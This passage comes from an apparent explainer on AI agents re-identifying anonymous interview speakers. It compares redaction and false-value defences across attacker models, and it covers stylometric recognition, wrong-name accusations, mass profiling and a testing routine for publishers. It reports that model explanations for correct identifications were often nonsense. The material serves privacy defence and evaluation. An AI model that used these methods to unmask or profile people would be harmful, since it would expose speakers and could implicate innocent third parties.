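| Before training | 8.22% | 20% | 40% |
| After training | 2.66% | 77% | 52% |

Training mainly made Qwen mark less harmless text. It still missed nearly half of what its teacher model marked. The researchers didn't test redacting the teacher's spans, so it's unclear whether those misses matter. Better training would be worthwhile if removing those spans left far fewer people identifiable. If removing them made no difference, the remaining clues must be in text that neither model marked.

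The training data included records from the attackers used in the test, and every interview had the same eight basic questions. The researchers say the method needs tests on new attackers and other kinds of people before anyone relies on it.

### Identification without a search

Without web access, three of the models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 speakers from what they had learned in training. Even with search, Kimi and GLM often put the right name into a query before any result had mentioned it. When the researchers repeated the attack on those interviews without search, the two models were still right about 80% of the time. Taking a revealing page off the web therefore wouldn't protect these speakers.

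The speakers included many journalists, film-makers and company founders, who are more likely than most people to appear in training data. The training data may also have included the r/IAmA posts, since the researchers could block that forum only in the search results. The defence test doesn't show how well editing works against recall from training data, because its only attacker without search, GPT-4.1 mini, identified just 11.2% of the speakers before any editing.

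A model may also recognise people by their writing style. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished political column, without a search. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a similar result with part of a book by its writer Tom Chivers. This is weaker evidence because the book came out in 2019 and may have been in the model's training data. Claude failed to identify people who had published little or nothing under their own names.

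Piper found that the model's explanations for its correct guesses were often nonsense. That is a problem for adversarial anonymisation, which uses the attacker's explanations to decide what to edit. If the real clue is a punctuation habit but the explanation cites the choice of film, the editor will remove the mention of the film and leave the punctuation unchanged.

*AgentDoxx* can't measure this risk, because one model wrote all 822 interviews and none of them is in the speaker's own style. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) comes closer. It considers a chatbot company that tries to work out who wrote its users' anonymous conversations. The researchers found that several rewriting defences, including the style-changing tool StyleRemix and a program that scrubs prompts, made almost no difference to the attack.

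### When the agent names the wrong person

A failed identification can harm someone who had nothing to do with the text. In some of the *AgentDoxx* attacks, the right name was in the search results but the agent didn't choose it. In 81.6% of those cases, the agent named someone else. If the interview criticises an employer, that person may be blamed for the criticism. When Piper tried a friend's messages from a private chat group, Claude named two other members of the group.

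An attacker can avoid most of these mistakes by acting only on confident answers. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all the names offered were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high or very high confidence. A careless attacker, or one who only wants somebody to accuse, may also act on the less confident answers.

The defence table counts only correct names, so a defence that led every attacker to name the wrong person would get a perfect score. This matters most for false values, because they change the clues without removing them, and a false employer or home town could fit a real person.

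### Attackers from 2025 and 2026

The table compares two OpenAI models with web search on the same 143 interviews. GPT-4.1 mini dates from April 2025. GPT-5.6 Terra dates from July 2026 and was run at its highest reasoning effort.

| Defence | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 95.1% |
| Entity masking | 26.6% | 79.0% |
| Redaction of learned spans | 11.2% | 50.3% |
| False values | 15.4% | 46.2% |

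Span redaction protected about eight speakers in nine against the older model, GPT-4.1 mini, but only half against the newer one. The difference isn't all due to 15 months of progress, because GPT-4.1 mini was a small model even for its time. But people often use small, cheap models for tests like these, and anyone who had relied on this one would have overestimated the protection.

Agents have also become better at collecting evidence about a known person, which they need to do when they check a candidate. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reported that agents matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and estimated that a typical one would take 30 hours of human work. The agents also used methods other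 than web search, such as working out a time zone from records of changes to computer code. They knew whom they were investigating, so the study doesn't measure how well agents identify an anonymous speaker, but it suggests that a test limited to ten web searches will understate what a determined attacker can do.

### A testing routine

A hospital or research team that wants to publish sanitised text has one advantage over the researchers who attacked Anthropic's interviews. It usually knows who the speakers are, so it can check the attackers' answers. These results suggest the following routine:

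1. Attack the unedited texts first, on systems that are allowed to hold them. If the attackers can't identify anyone there, their failure on the edited versions means little.
2. Use several attackers from different companies, including a strong one without web access, and run each more than once. Count a text as exposed if any run names the right person. After the false values, the best single attacker identified 56.6% of the speakers, but at least one of the 12 identified 69.2%.
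3. Record wrong names and look at what the agent found as well as what it answered. When the researchers instructed the agents to protect privacy, mean accuracy fell to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld a name, the right one had already appeared in its search results. A real attacker wouldn't include that instruction.
4. Check which facts a reader can still recover from the edited text, and compare defences that change similar amounts of it.
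5. Repeat the attacks when a stronger model comes out.

The third item also shows why an average can mislead. Under the privacy instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort correctly identified none of the speakers, while GPT-5 Mini at its lowest still identified 58.0%.

New models seem to be a better reason to repeat a test than the passing of time. In the repeated attacks for *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, four of the 51 outcomes changed between spring and July, only one more than changed within a day. Over a longer period, though, the web changes. One of the scientists in Li's study escaped identification, apparently because the paper they described was still under review. Once it is published, an agent no better than the one Li used may find it, and by then other people will have copies of the interview.
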